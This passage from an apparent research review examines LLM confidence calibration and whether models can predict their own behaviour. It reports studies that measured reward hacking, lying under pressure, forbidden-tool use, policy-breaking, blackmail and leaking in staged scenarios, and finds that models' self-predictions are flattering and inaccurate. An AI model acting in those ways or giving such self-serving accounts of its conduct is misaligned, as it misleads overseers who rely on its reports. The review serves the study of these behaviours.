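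A confidence signal can even look better when its score and its label describe different answers. Kim and Kang used the token probability of the official correct answer instead of the model's own answer, but kept the label for the model's answer. AUROC rose from .757 to .783 in the original context. The rise is misleading because the score uses the answer key, which nobody has when deciding whether to trust a new answer.

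The labels that mark answers as right or wrong can also be inaccurate. Karmakar and Chatterjee asked models to reason before answering, but the marking program read only the first character of each reply. Average accuracy on a science test appeared to fall from 80% to 14%. Searching the same replies for the final answer recovered 94% of the loss. If they had used the faulty labels, the models would have looked extremely overconfident in every confidence format.

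### A checklist for comparing formats

- Store each answer and grade it once. Check that every confidence score refers to that exact text.
- Publish the full prompt for each score, including the words directly before the answer, and the formula for combining token probabilities.
- Read token confidence under the prompt that will be in use, and set thresholds again whenever that prompt changes.
- Record whether the answer appeared as the model's own or as the user's, and the exact wording of the confidence request.
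- Look at the distribution of stated scores before computing anything. If three values cover most replies, try a scale from 0 to 20.
- Count refusals and unreadable replies separately for each model and prompt, and compare formats only on answers that have a score in both.
- Read some of the graded replies by hand to check the marking.
- Report AUROC beside ECE, the correlation between the two scores across individual answers, and a margin of error for the difference between formats.

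## Comparing forecasts before an attempt with judgements after it

To test whether a model's forecasts agree with its correctness judgements, a researcher must ask it for an estimate both before and after it answers each question. Questions that the model answers in one step, such as trivia or short maths problems, suit this best because almost nothing except the answer comes between the two estimates.

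### The procedure

1. Choose questions with known answers that are hard enough for the model to get many of them wrong.
2. Show the model each question in a fresh conversation and ask for the chance that it would answer correctly. Tell it not to solve the problem, and limit the reply to a few words.
3. Ask the question in a second fresh conversation that does not contain the forecast. Store the answer and grade it.
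4. Show the question and the stored answer in a third conversation. Ask for the chance that the answer is correct, on the same scale and in nearly the same words as before.
5. Compare the two estimates question by question. Report the average, overconfidence and AUROC of each, and the correlation between them.

The conversations are separate because a model that can see its earlier forecast may simply repeat it. Step 4 also needs a fixed rule for whether the answer is presented as the model's own, since Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that models assign more confidence to an answer when it is.

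If a model's answers vary from run to run, one attempt per question is a poor test of a forecast, because even a perfect forecast of a 70% chance of success can't identify which runs will fail. A judgement made after each run might identify them, so discrimination can look better after the attempt even though the forecast could not have been improved. The researcher can repeat step 3 several times and compare the forecast with the share of successes, or remove most of the variation by setting the model to always choose its most probable token.

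### Solving the problem while forecasting

The main risk is in step 2, where the model may work out the answer before it gives the forecast. The forecast is then a judgement of whether an answer the researcher never sees is correct, and the two estimates may agree closely just because both judge an answer already worked out. The forecast also loses its practical advantage of taking less computation than an attempt.

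Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, guarded against this with a prompt that told the models not to solve the problem and to reply only with a percentage. The open models could write no more than 32 tokens. This limit rules out solutions that need many written steps, as competition maths problems usually do, but it doesn't stop a model from recalling a fact. A model processes the whole question before it writes its first token, and that may be enough to find the answer to a question such as "What is the capital of Australia?"

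Kale's measurements indicate how much information is available at that point. Kale recorded the activations (the internal numbers a model computes as it processes text) of five open models just before they wrote their forecasts, then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict from them whether the later answer would be right. The probes had an AUROC of .70 on factual questions and .63 on both logic and maths, while the models' written forecasts averaged between .55 and .61. The activations may reflect only how hard a question looks, so this doesn't prove that the models had already found their answers. But some information about the coming answer is clearly available even when a model can't reason in writing first.

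Some closed models reason in text that the user doesn't see, so a short visible reply is weak evidence that the model made its forecast without first attempting the task. Researchers should switch off the hidden reasoning where possible and check the provider's token count.

### Small gains after answering

Kale's main comparison covered GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on nine question sets in three domains. Each model gave a forecast, answered the question, and then estimated the chance that its answer was correct.

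| Models and domain | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, factual | .20 | .19 | .57 | .61 |
| GPT-5.4, logic | .38 | .29 | .68 | .69 |
| GPT-5.4, maths | .38 | .32 | .72 | .75 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, factual | .07 | .08 | .66 | .70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, logic | .34 | .27 | .77 | .70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, maths | .19 | .11 | .50 | .79 |
| Five open models, factual | .33 | .27 | .61 | .66 |
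| Five open models, logic | .38 | .35 | .55 | .59 |
| Five open models, maths | .33 | .29 | .59 | .62 |

Judgements made after answering were usually a little better than forecasts made before. Counting each open model separately, AUROC rose in 20 of the 21 combinations of model and domain, and ECE fell in 19. The exception for AUROC was Claude Sonnet 4.6 on logic, where it fell from .77 to .70. Most of the individual changes are no larger than the variation between repeated samples of questions, so their consistent direction is better evidence than any single change.

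Kale concludes that answering first improves models' judgements about themselves most in maths, because working through a long problem reveals information that the question alone does not. This explanation is plausible, but almost all the evidence for it comes from Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose maths forecasts were no better than guessing and whose judgements after answering reached an AUROC of .79. For GPT-5.4 and the open models, AUROC in maths rose by only about .03.

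Two features of the design limit what we can conclude from these numbers. The forecast prompt told the models to think about the number of steps and the ways they might fail, but the later prompt did not, so the wording changed along with the timing. Kale also selected questions so that neither right nor wrong answers made up more than 65% of a set. This selection makes the before-and-after comparison steadier, but a user would see different ECE values on ordinary questions.

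Getting a judgement after an answer took about 2.3 to 2.5 times as much computation as getting a forecast before it. Kale therefore trained a second kind of probe to predict, from the activations before the answer, the score that a probe would give afterwards. On factual questions its AUROC was .73, compared with .70 for the ordinary probe before the answer and .76 for the one after. It still worked on a new question set from the same domain, but training it on one domain, such as factual questions, gave no consistent benefit in another, such as maths.

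### Totals for a block of questions

Two other studies found that answering first often made confidence less accurate. Both compared totals, such as the answer to "How many of these 20 will you get right?", rather than probabilities for each question.

*Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025) compared chatbots with people. In three separate experiments, participants guessed what 20 rough sketches depicted, answered 22 trivia questions, or answered 30 questions about life at an unnamed university, whose answers could not be looked up. Participants did a short practice round with feedback, forecast their total for the main round, completed it, and then estimated how many they had got right. Each chatbot did the sketch task 30 times and each of the other two tasks 100 times. The table gives the averages.

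| Task and participant | Correct | Forecast | Estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sketches (20): ChatGPT-4 | 12.5 | 13.2 | 16.1 |
| Sketches: Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.9 | 10.0 | 14.4 |
| Sketches: people | 12.4 | 13.1 | 12.9 |
| Trivia (22): GPT-4o | 13.8 | 17.1 | 17.2 |
| Trivia: Gemini 1.5 Flash | 9.8 | 14.8 | 16.5 |
| Trivia: Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 16.2 | 14.1 | 15.1 |
| Trivia: Claude 3.5 Haiku | 13.2 | 14.8 | 13.7 |
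| Trivia: people | 11.5 | 11.2 | 9.7 |
| University (30): GPT-4o | 16.3 | 22.7 | 22.9 |
| University: Gemini 2.0 Flash | 16.7 | 17.8 | 20.2 |
| University: Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.3 | 18.9 | 20.3 |
| University: Claude 3.5 Haiku | 14.1 | 18.0 | 17.5 |
| University: people | 15.5 | 18.0 | 16.7 |

The chatbots' estimates rose after the task in 8 of the 10 cases, while people's fell every time. The average error of the chatbots' estimates grew in six cases, stayed about the same in one and shrank in three. Gemini 1.5 Flash identified about one of 20 sketches and afterwards estimated 14, so attempting the task does not seem to have helped it judge its score. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet's trivia forecast was too low, so its higher estimate afterwards was closer to its actual score. Claude 3.5 Haiku's estimates fell both times and became more accurate. Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain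 Overconfident*, a public summary of the research, reports that only humans appeared able to adjust their expectations, which overlooks the Claude results.

The participants in this study made their forecasts before seeing the questions. A chatbot could base its forecast only on the practice round and its general expectations, so the estimates made before and after the attempt differ in the information available as well as in timing. Both estimates are totals, so they can't show whether participants could tell which questions they would get right or had got right. Participants also rated their confidence in each guess as they made it, but they gave no forecasts for single questions to compare with those ratings.

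Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, let the models see the questions before forecasting. They gave GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B ten questions at a time. One prompt asked how many the model could answer correctly, without asking for answers. Another asked the model to answer all ten and then estimate how many it had got right. Across nine sets of science questions, the average ECE was lower for the forecasts than for the estimates given with answers: .13 against .18 for GPT-4o, .14 against .39 for Claude 3 Sonnet, and .14 against .25 for Llama 3 70B. (These averages come from the results for each subject, because the paper's summary column appears to swap GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet.)

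Some of this advantage comes from the forecasts being lower, which improves calibration on hard questions, where models are overconfident, but worsens it on easy ones. In high-school and college biology, where the models got roughly 90% right, the forecasts had higher ECE than the judgements made after the attempt in five of six cases. Xu and colleagues note that forecasting without answering can produce underconfidence on easier tasks.

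A uniform drop can't explain everything. On one set of factual questions, GPT-4o was right 74% of the time. It forecast 75%, and estimated 78% when it also answered the questions. On SimpleQA, a much harder set, it was right 36% of the time and forecast 25%, but its estimate when it also answered was again 78%. Only the forecast was lower on the harder set. This comparison covers one model and 100 questions from each set, so it is more a striking example than a general result.

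### How discrimination can improve while overconfidence grows

Seeing an answer can raise a model's confidence in it whether it is right or wrong, which increases overconfidence. It can also reveal flaws that lower confidence in some of the wrong answers, which improves discrimination between right and wrong ones. A model can therefore become more overconfident and better at discriminating at the same time.

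Suppose a model forecasts 50% for each of ten questions and gets five right. Its overconfidence is 0 and its AUROC is .5. After answering, it gives 95% to each right answer and 80% to each wrong one. Its average confidence rises to 87.5%, which increases overconfidence to .375, but its AUROC rises to 1. A user who accepts every answer above 75% would accept all five errors, but one who used a record of past results to raise the threshold to 90% would accept only the right answers.

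This could partly reconcile the studies. Kale compared AUROC, which usually improved after answering, while Cash and colleagues and Xu and colleagues compared only totals, which were often too high after answering. But this doesn't explain why ECE usually fell after answering in Kale's experiment and was usually higher with answers in Xu's. The models, questions and prompts all differed, and Kale asked for one probability per question while Xu and colleagues asked for a total out of ten. A new test should report both overconfidence and AUROC before and after answering on the same questions, which no study here does.

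### Choices before and after answering

Instead of asking for numbers, a researcher can let the model choose what to do. Cacioli (2026), in *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, gave 524 questions in six tasks to 20 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek R1. In five tasks, with 452 questions in all, the model answered and then chose whether to keep or withdraw the answer and whether to bet on it. The main score is the difference in withdrawal rates:

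withdrawal gap = share of wrong answers withdrawn − share of right answers withdrawn

A model that withdraws half its wrong answers and a tenth of its right ones has a gap of 40 percentage points. A model that withdraws all of its answers, or none of them, has a gap of 0.

In the sixth task, the model chose how to handle each of 72 questions before attempting it. It could answer directly for full credit, take a hint for half credit, or decline for a quarter. A wrong direct answer earned nothing. Cacioli measured these choices by the share of questions each model answered directly. The correlation between that share and the model's average withdrawal gap in the other tasks was .17, with a 95% interval from −.29 to .57.

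#### Why a correlation of .17 does not show independence

The interval includes 0, but also .5, which would be a substantial relationship. If the true correlation were .5, a study of 20 models would detect it only 62% of the time, and at .3 only 25% of the time. The correlation between ranks was −.14, so even the sign depends on how the correlation is calculated. Cacioli acknowledges that the correlation alone doesn't establish independence.

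The withdrawal gap measures whether a model's choices separate right answers from wrong ones, while the share of direct answers measures only how often the model chose to answer directly, on a different set of questions. A model that answered half the questions directly would get the same share whether it picked that half perfectly or at random.

The payoffs make the share of direct answers even harder to interpret. A model with a chance p of being right earns p points on average by answering directly and at most half a point by taking a hint, so it should answer directly whenever p is above one half. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered directly on 71 of the 72 questions (98.6%), and its score of .910 implies that only about six of those answers were wrong. A model that forecast well would also have answered directly on nearly all of these questions.

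#### What the contrasting models add

Cacioli relies mainly on individual models whose two scores conflict. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest average withdrawal gap, 39 points, but almost never asked for help beforehand. GPT-5.4 had a gap of 28 points and answered directly as often as Sonnet. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a gap of 32 points and took a hint on 14% of the questions. Gemma 3 27B showed the reverse pattern. Its gap was only 11 points, but it answered just 36% of the questions directly.

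Such cases can show that a high score on one measure does not guarantee a high score on the other, which a weak correlation can't show. It is less clear whether they show two separate abilities. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had little reason to ask for help on questions it mostly got right, and Gemma's caution counts as good forecasting only if it asked for help on the questions it would have failed. To check that, a researcher would also have to make each model answer all 72 questions.

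Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, used that design with six models on hard tasks. They first made each model answer every question, then let it abstain. When forced to answer, Claude 4.5 Sonnet was right on 28% of the questions. When it could abstain, it was right on 32% of those it chose to answer. This rose to 35% when it first reflected on its confidence, and to 39% when it first reflected on the effort the question would take. Its choices about which questions to answer therefore somewhat predicted its success, and how well they did so depended on the wording of the request.

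The option to abstain hardly helped Gemini 3 Flash, whose accuracy was 52% when it was forced to answer and at most 53% when it could abstain. Yet its ratings before answering did help predict which questions it would get right. A model that never declines may therefore be able to forecast its failures but not act on those forecasts, which is another reason not to treat Cacioli's direct-answer rate as a measure of forecasting ability.

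#### Variation across tasks

A model's withdrawal gap in one of Cacioli's tasks is a poor predictor of its gap in another. Claude Sonnet 4.6's gap ranged from 8 points when learning invented words to 93 points when comparing quantities. GLM-5's gap was 0 when judging factual claims and 59 points in a social reasoning task. Cacioli sorted the models into those that keep nearly everything, those that withdraw nearly everything and those that withdraw selectively, and 12 of the 20 did not have a stable profile across tasks. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely scores on different tasks rise and fall together, was .54, where 1 would mean complete consistency.

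Cacioli expected variation, because people's ability to judge their own answers also differs between subjects. But much of the spread may be noise, because accurate models make few errors from which to calculate the withdrawal gap. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 86 of the 88 quantity questions right (97.7%). Withdrawing both wrong answers and 6 of the right ones would produce its reported gap of 93 points, while withdrawing only one of the wrong answers would have reduced the gap to 43. GLM-5's gap of 59 points is based on five wrong answers. Each model was asked each question only once. Moving the cut-offs for the three groups by five percentage points also changes the classification of 9 or 10 of the 20 models.

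Some failures were much more uniform across models. One task included six questions designed to mislead. Of the 20 models, 17 got all six wrong, and they kept and bet on all six answers.

### Limits that models set for themselves

A forecast can also be a general claim about what a model can and cannot do. Kale and Nadadur (2025), in *Line of Duty*, asked five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to write tasks close to the edge of their abilities, half of them feasible for the model and half infeasible. Each infeasible task came with a reason, such as missing context or too much computation. The researchers then gave each model 800 of its own tasks, which it could either complete or reject as infeasible, with a reason.

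The best agreement between the two stages was 80%, and averages over two prompting styles ranged from 71% to 78%. Kale and Nadadur conclude that even the best models misjudge their capabilities at least 20% of the time. That conclusion is too strong, because their measure counts it as a disagreement when a model rejects a task both times but for different reasons. They also have no correct answers to compare the model's judgements with. When a model completes a task it had called infeasible, they don't check whether the result is good, so the study shows how often a model's two judgements conflict but not which is right.

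The direction of the conflicts depended on the kind of limit. For limits of expertise or computation, the conflicts in all five models were mostly rejections of tasks that the model had written as feasible. This is the opposite of the rise in confidence that Cash and colleagues usually found, perhaps because these models could still refuse at the second judgement, while the chatbots in the other study had already answered. For missing or incoherent context, the conflicts in four of the five models were mostly completions of tasks that the model had written as infeasible. Mistral Large rejected only 17% of its own infeasible tasks of this kind for the reason it had originally given, and GPT-4o 36%. For limits of expertise and computation, the figures were 82% and 94%. A model's general statements about what it can't do therefore predict its refusals better in some areas than in others, so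 a test should report each area separately.

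## Comparing what models say they would do with what they do

A user might want a model to predict other behaviours besides refusing a task. For example, a company that puts a model in charge of refunds may want to know how often the model would break the refund rules for a customer who keeps pleading. Checking such a prediction requires measuring the behaviour itself.

### How to score a behaviour prediction

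Sycophancy is the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In one test, a model answers a question correctly and the user then insists that another option is right. Researchers record whether the model gives in, and they can also check whether the model predicts this behaviour.

1. Choose conditions in which the behaviour may vary, such as questions from different school and university subjects.
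2. Run the test many times in each condition and record how often the model gives in.
3. In a separate conversation, describe each condition and ask in how many cases out of 100 the model would give in.
4. Calculate the correlation between predicted and measured rates across conditions, and the average difference between them.
5. Estimate the highest correlation that a perfect predictor could reach, given the noise in the measured rates.
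6. Get predictions of the same rates from an outsider.

Without step 6, a correct prediction is easy to misread. Suppose a model predicts that it will give in on 35% of law questions and 15% of arithmetic questions, and it actually gives in on 40% and 10%. The prediction is good, but if most models give in more often on law, anyone familiar with chatbots could have made it. A prediction is self-specific only if it fits the model making it better than it fits other models. The outsider used for comparison can be a second model that has studied the first one's behaviour, the same model answering a question about AI systems in general, or the average behaviour of other models. The two main studies of behaviour prediction chose different outsiders, which is one reason they reached different conclusions.

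### Predicting a single answer

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) gave models individual prompts and recorded their outputs. In a separate conversation, they showed the model the same prompt and asked about one property of the output it would give, such as its second character or whether it would favour a short-term or a long-term option. If a model continues a list of countries with "Peru", the correct prediction of the second character is "e". A model's training text is unlikely to contain such facts about its outputs.

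Binder and colleagues then fine-tuned each model (trained it further) on about 30,000 examples of its own behaviour. To create the outsider, they fine-tuned a second model on the first model's behaviour, so that both learned from the same kind of data.

| Model whose behaviour is predicted | Correct when it predicts itself | Correct when the other model predicts it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% |
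| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% |

Each model predicted itself better than the other model did, by 16.7 and 12.8 percentage points. If one model were just better at this sort of question, it would have predicted both models more accurately. But even after training, the models were wrong about themselves half the time. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) also objects that two models with different training data or learning tendencies may differ in how well they can learn each other's behaviour. This could give a model an advantage in predicting itself without privileged access to its own workings.

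Binder and colleagues also tested whether the models had only memorised their records. After a model had learned to predict itself, they changed its behaviour. Its predictions followed the new behaviour, although the record it had learned from described the old one. A model that had only memorised the record would have kept predicting its former answers.

Binder and colleagues found that the skill did not extend to more complex tasks or to tasks unlike those in training. The trained models did poorly at predicting properties of longer outputs and at predicting their own sycophancy. In *LLMs can learn about themselves by introspection*, a post about the paper, the researchers say it is easy to run experiments in which models have no advantage in predicting themselves. They suggest that self-prediction may work by self-simulation, in which the model begins to work out its answer internally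 and uses that to identify the property it was asked about. That would explain why long outputs are harder, since the model would have to work out many words before it reached the property.

The Situational Awareness Dataset, a 2024 collection of tests of what models know about themselves, contains a task of the same kind called Predict Tokens, in which a model predicts which token it would produce in a given context. Like the hypothetical questions, the task concerns one response to one prompt, so the refund company could learn little from a good score about how often its model breaks rules.

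### Predicting a tendency

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested predictions of tendencies. They used nine evaluations:

- sycophancy, measured as described above
- accuracy on exam questions
- reward hacking, here choosing an answer the model believes is wrong because it earns more points
- demographic bias in decisions such as loans and parole
- lying under pressure
- use of a forbidden tool under pressure
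- breaking an airline's policy for an insistent customer
- handing such a customer over to a human
- blackmail, leaking and similar acts in staged scenarios

The twelve entries came from nine models, because Blandfort and Pawar ran Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro both with and without reasoning. The other six models were small or medium-sized. They used one part of the data to choose the best prompt for each method, and wrote down the results they expected before scoring the other part. The table shows the correlation between predicted and measured rates on that other part, averaged over models and evaluations.

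| Information available | Model about itself | Model about AI agents in general | Outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | .04 | .16 | .10 (other models, about themselves) |
| Descriptions of two situations, to choose the likelier | .22 | not tested | not tested |
| The model's own measured rates in other conditions | .19 | not tested | .28 (Claude Sonnet 4) |
| The exact test items | .24 | .28 | .35 (other models, about themselves) |
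| Other models' measured behaviour | not applicable | not applicable | .53 (their average) |

Direct self-report, in which the model reads a description and states a rate, was almost useless, scoring .04. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, said it would give in to the user 0% of the time in every subject. A prediction that is the same for every subject cannot rank the subjects, so it scores zero however often the model gives in.

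Asking models which of two situations was more likely to produce the behaviour raised the correlation to .22. This format makes the model rank situations without stating how often it would show the behaviour. On the forbidden-tool evaluation, where every model predicted that it would never misbehave, the correlation rose from .00 to .21. Direct self-report is therefore weak partly because of the question format. But Blandfort and Pawar do not report a paired comparison that asks about AI agents in general, so the gain could come from general knowledge about which situations are risky.

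The models predicted their own behavior best when they saw the exact test items and predicted their response to each one, with a correlation of .24. When they were asked about capable AI agents in general, the correlation was .28. The difference of −.03 (after rounding) has a 95% interval from −.10 to .03, so asking about the model itself gave no detectable benefit.

#### How much of the answer is about the model

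Other models' answers about themselves, averaged together, predicted a model's behaviour better than its own answers did (.35 against .24). Averaging gives the other models an advantage because it removes some of the errors peculiar to each. In a fairer comparison, which used one model's answers at a time, the answers correlated only slightly more with that model's own behaviour (.27) than with other models' behaviour (.25).

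A model's record was no more useful to the model itself than to others. Claude Sonnet 4, which was not one of the tested models, made better predictions from the records (.28) than the models did from their own (.19). Since Claude Sonnet 4 might just be a better forecaster, Blandfort and Pawar also had six models read one another's records. The correlation averaged .24 when a model read its own record and .25 when it read another's.

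These results would mean little if the models all behaved alike, because there would be nothing self-specific to predict. Blandfort and Pawar estimated how much there was with this formula:

self-specific share = 1 − (r / c)²

Here r is the correlation between a model's measured rates and the average of the other models' rates, and c is the highest correlation that noise allows. If r is .60 and c is .90, the share of reliable variation that is not common to the group is .56. The estimated share was only about .04 for exam accuracy, because models mostly find the same subjects hard, but about .97 for breaking airline policy. If models knew their own tendencies, it should therefore show in the airline evaluation. Predictions from the exact items correlated with behaviour at only .11, compared with −.09 for the question about AI agents in general and .24 for the average of other models' answers.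 This comparison is noisy because it covers only seven conditions, and the models saw only the start of each conversation, not how the customer would push back.

One result leaves room for some self-knowledge. After Blandfort and Pawar accounted for the other models' average behaviour, predictions from the exact items still correlated at .12 with the model's own behaviour (interval .05 to .20). Most of this correlation came from demographic bias and sycophancy. It may partly reflect general knowledge about AI systems that the average of these particular models missed, so it is at most a hint of self-knowledge.

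#### Noise ceilings

Noise in the measured rates also lowers these correlations. If a model truly gives in 30% of the time and the researcher tries 20 questions, the standard error is about 10 percentage points, so measured rates of 20% or 40% would be common.

Blandfort and Pawar define the noise ceiling as the highest correlation that a perfect predictor could reach. For each model and evaluation, they simulated 300 pairs of repeated measurements from the observed rates and used the correlation between the repeats to estimate reliability. The ceiling is the square root of that reliability, so a reliability of .81 gives a ceiling of .90. This calculation applies Spearman's correction for attenuation in reverse and assumes no noise in the predictions.

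Of the 108 combinations of model and evaluation, they dropped six because the reliability was below .50, which corresponds to a ceiling of about .71, and nine because the model never showed the behaviour. In the remaining 93, the median prediction from the exact items reached 27% of its ceiling, while the average behaviour of other models reached 69%. Noise in the measured behaviour therefore can't explain the weak self-predictions, and neither can noise in the answers, which had a split-half reliability between .80 and .95.

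Dropping the models that never misbehaved was necessary because a correlation can't be calculated when the measured rate is always zero. But it also means that a model gets no credit for correctly saying it would never blackmail anyone. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 fall into this group on the blackmail and leaking scenarios.

#### Larger models

The frontier models were not clearly better than the smaller models at describing themselves. On four evaluations that suited both groups, the correlation between direct self-reports and behaviour was only .02 higher for the frontier models, though the interval (−.12 to .17) is too wide to rule out a useful improvement. Across the twelve entries, models with higher exam accuracy tended to give somewhat better direct self-reports (a correlation of .48), but with so few entries this trend could easily be due to chance.

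### The flattering bias

Asking models about themselves rather than about AI agents in general did not improve the order of their predictions, but it did change the level. On the six evaluations where a high rate means misbehaviour, models predicted rates .15 lower for themselves than for agents in general when they read a description, and .09 lower when they saw the exact items. On exam accuracy, where a high rate is flattering, they predicted higher rates for themselves than for other agents. The predictions shifted in whichever direction would look good, so a general preference for low numbers cannot explain the difference.

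The likely reason is that models answer "would you?" by stating a policy, but answer a question about AI agents in general by estimating a frequency. In an experiment that varied the wording, 72% of the answers about the model itself were exactly zero, compared with 49% of those about AI agents in general. Explaining the test more fully sometimes lowered models' predictions about themselves. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's average prediction fell from 75% to 0% when the prompt explained that reward hacking meant picking a wrong answer for points.

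Models' predictions about themselves can be more accurate than their predictions about AI agents in general, even when they are more flattering. When models were given only a description of reward hacking, their predictions about themselves were on average .02 too low, while their predictions about AI agents in general were .31 too high. On the forbidden-tool evaluation, both were too low, by .42 and .35 respectively. Asking about AI agents in general reduces the denial, but the resulting predictions still have to be checked against measured behaviour before anyone relies on them.

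The general question also doesn't just raise the answers and leave the conditions in the same order. With the exact items, answers to the two questions correlated at only .43 across conditions, although they predicted behaviour about equally well. Averaging the two predictions barely helped, whereas averaging two such scores helped a great deal in the example of eight tasks at the start of this report. On the part of the data used for choosing prompts, the average correlated with behaviour at .31, against .30 for the general question alone. The two answers seem to contain much the same useful information but different errors, and not enough of those errors cancel.

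### Training that changes the behaviour

If models don't know their own tendencies, a developer could try to teach them. Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models on records of their own answers to yes-or-no questions about what they would do, in 151 categories. Each model learned to predict how often it would answer "yes" to questions of a given kind. They tested whether it could predict its acquiescence gap, which is how much more readily it accepts a description of its behaviour when accepting means "yes" than when it means "no". This gap varies widely between models, so general knowledge of AI systems is little help in predicting it.

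Fine-tuning a model to predict its own behaviour may also change that behaviour, because it adjusts the network that produces it. The researchers measured the behaviour again after fine-tuning. The table shows how well each model's predictions correlated with its behaviour in 40 categories left out of training.

| Model | Before training | After training, against new behaviour | After training, against old behaviour | Change in the gap |
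|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | .46 | .93 | .74 | .27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | .76 | .95 | .94 | .05 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | .76 | .85 | .95 | .12 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −.17 | .72 | .71 | .04 |

All four models improved, so self-prediction of this kind can be taught. Blandfort and Pawar warn that a trained model's predictions may partly describe how it behaved before training. Qwen's figures fit this, since its predictions match its old behaviour better than its new behaviour. The paper's example is Llama, whose behaviour changed most, but in the published figures Llama's predictions match its new behaviour better. Either way, comparing a trained model's predictions only with its behaviour before training will give the wrong score.

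Training can also make a model easier for everyone to predict. After Gemma was trained on its own record, the correlation between its direct self-reports and its demographic bias rose by .41. But the correlation between its bias and the average of the other models, which involves no self-report, rose too, by .12, because Gemma had become more typical. Subtracting the second gain from the first leaves .29 that may be self-specific. For the other three models, the same subtraction leaves between .07 and .14. None of the training broadly improved results on the other evaluations, and most of the trained models still gave only denials on the forbidden-tool evaluation.

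### Why the two studies reached different conclusions

Binder's models learned to predict their own behavior better than an outsider could, but Blandfort and Pawar's models mostly could not do this. The results are compatible because the studies differ in three ways.

The two studies differ most in the task they set. Binder and colleagues asked models to predict a property of one short output, which a model might find by starting to produce that output. Blandfort and Pawar scored predictions of how a behaviour varied across many situations. Both studies tested sycophancy, and their results agree. Binder's models failed to predict their own sycophancy. In Blandfort and Pawar's study, when predictions of sycophancy were made from the exact items, those about the model itself (.37) were no better than those about AI agents in general (.43).

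The models' training also differed. The advantage Binder found appeared in models trained on thousands of examples of their own behaviour, while the main results in *Strangers to Themselves* come from models as their developers released them. To separate the effects of training and task, Blandfort and Pawar gave four models Binder's kind of training, with 30,000 examples each, and tested them on both tasks.

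| Model | Single answers, share correct | Tendencies from a description, correlation | Tendencies from exact items, correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 46% → 74% | .18 → .19 | .45 → .50 |
| Qwen3 30B | 34% → 70% | .13 → .20 | .23 → .24 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 53% → 65% | .03 → −.03 | .20 → .14 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 62% → 71% | .02 → .04 | .40 → .33 |

Training greatly improved the models' predictions of single answers but hardly improved their predictions of tendencies. This is the best evidence that the two are separate skills, since the same models had the same training. Blandfort and Pawar hypothesize that information about the next answer is already present inside the model as it reads a prompt, so training only has to connect it to the reply, while a rate across many situations is not present at any one moment. This doesn't fully explain the last column, where the model judged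 one item at a time and the researchers did the averaging. Perhaps the models learned to answer only the kinds of question included in the training, which would match Binder's failures on unfamiliar tasks.

The third difference is the control. Binder's outsider had to learn a model's behaviour from a limited set of examples, and might have done better with more examples or a better method. Blandfort and Pawar's strongest outsider had much more information, because it used other models' measured behaviour in the conditions being predicted. They don't treat beating it as a requirement for self-knowledge. The comparison with AI agents in general is closer to a fair test, because the same model receives the same items and only the subject of the question changes. Their repeat of Binder's training did not include a second model trained on the same answers, so it confirms that the skill can be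 taught but not that it is self-specific.

For the refund company, a model's statement about what it would do is therefore mainly a forecast about AI systems like it. Measured behaviour from similar models is a better guide where it exists.

### Questionnaires and behaviour

Researchers also compare models' answers to personality questionnaires with their behavior. They usually calculate the correlation across models, which shows whether models that describe themselves as more cautious also act more cautiously, but not whether a model can predict in which situations it will be cautious.

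Earlier attempts used questionnaires written for people, which may not cover the ways models differ. For *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 new items about things models do, such as adding unnecessary disclaimers or refusing harmless requests. Each of the 25 models answered every item 30 times, and the answers fell into five traits. To measure their behaviour, Contreras gave each model 20 ordinary requests, five times each, producing 2,500 responses. A panel of 151 people rated 300 of these responses, and three language models rated all 2,500.

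| Trait | Self-description and human ratings | Same, corrected for noise |
|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | .18 | .26 |
| Deference | −.10 | −.18 |
| Guardedness | −.14 | −.18 |
| Boldness | .10 | .14 |
| Verbosity | .40 | .71 |

The average correlation was .09, with an interval from −.07 to .18. Measurement noise does not explain this low agreement for most traits. The models' self-descriptions were highly reliable, as the opening section noted, and the human ratings of behaviour had reliabilities between .31 and .62, high enough to allow observed correlations of .55 to .78. Guardedness is the clearest case, because people's ratings of it were the most reliable of the five. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average.

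The correlation for verbosity, the apparent exception, has an interval from −.18 to .70, and models that called themselves wordy did not write noticeably more words (a correlation of .12). With 25 models, the correlation for any single trait is too uncertain to show which traits models can describe.

Contreras's questionnaire also measured the same tendencies in two formats, direct statements and short scenarios with four possible responses. The average correlation between the two formats across models was −.07, so they ranked the models differently. The results also depended on whether the judges were language models or people. For responsiveness, self-descriptions correlated at .53 with ratings by language models, but only .18 with ratings by people. A researcher who used only language models as judges might have concluded that models describe this trait fairly well. The difference between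 these correlations is only just statistically significant, and Contreras did not correct it for the number of comparisons.

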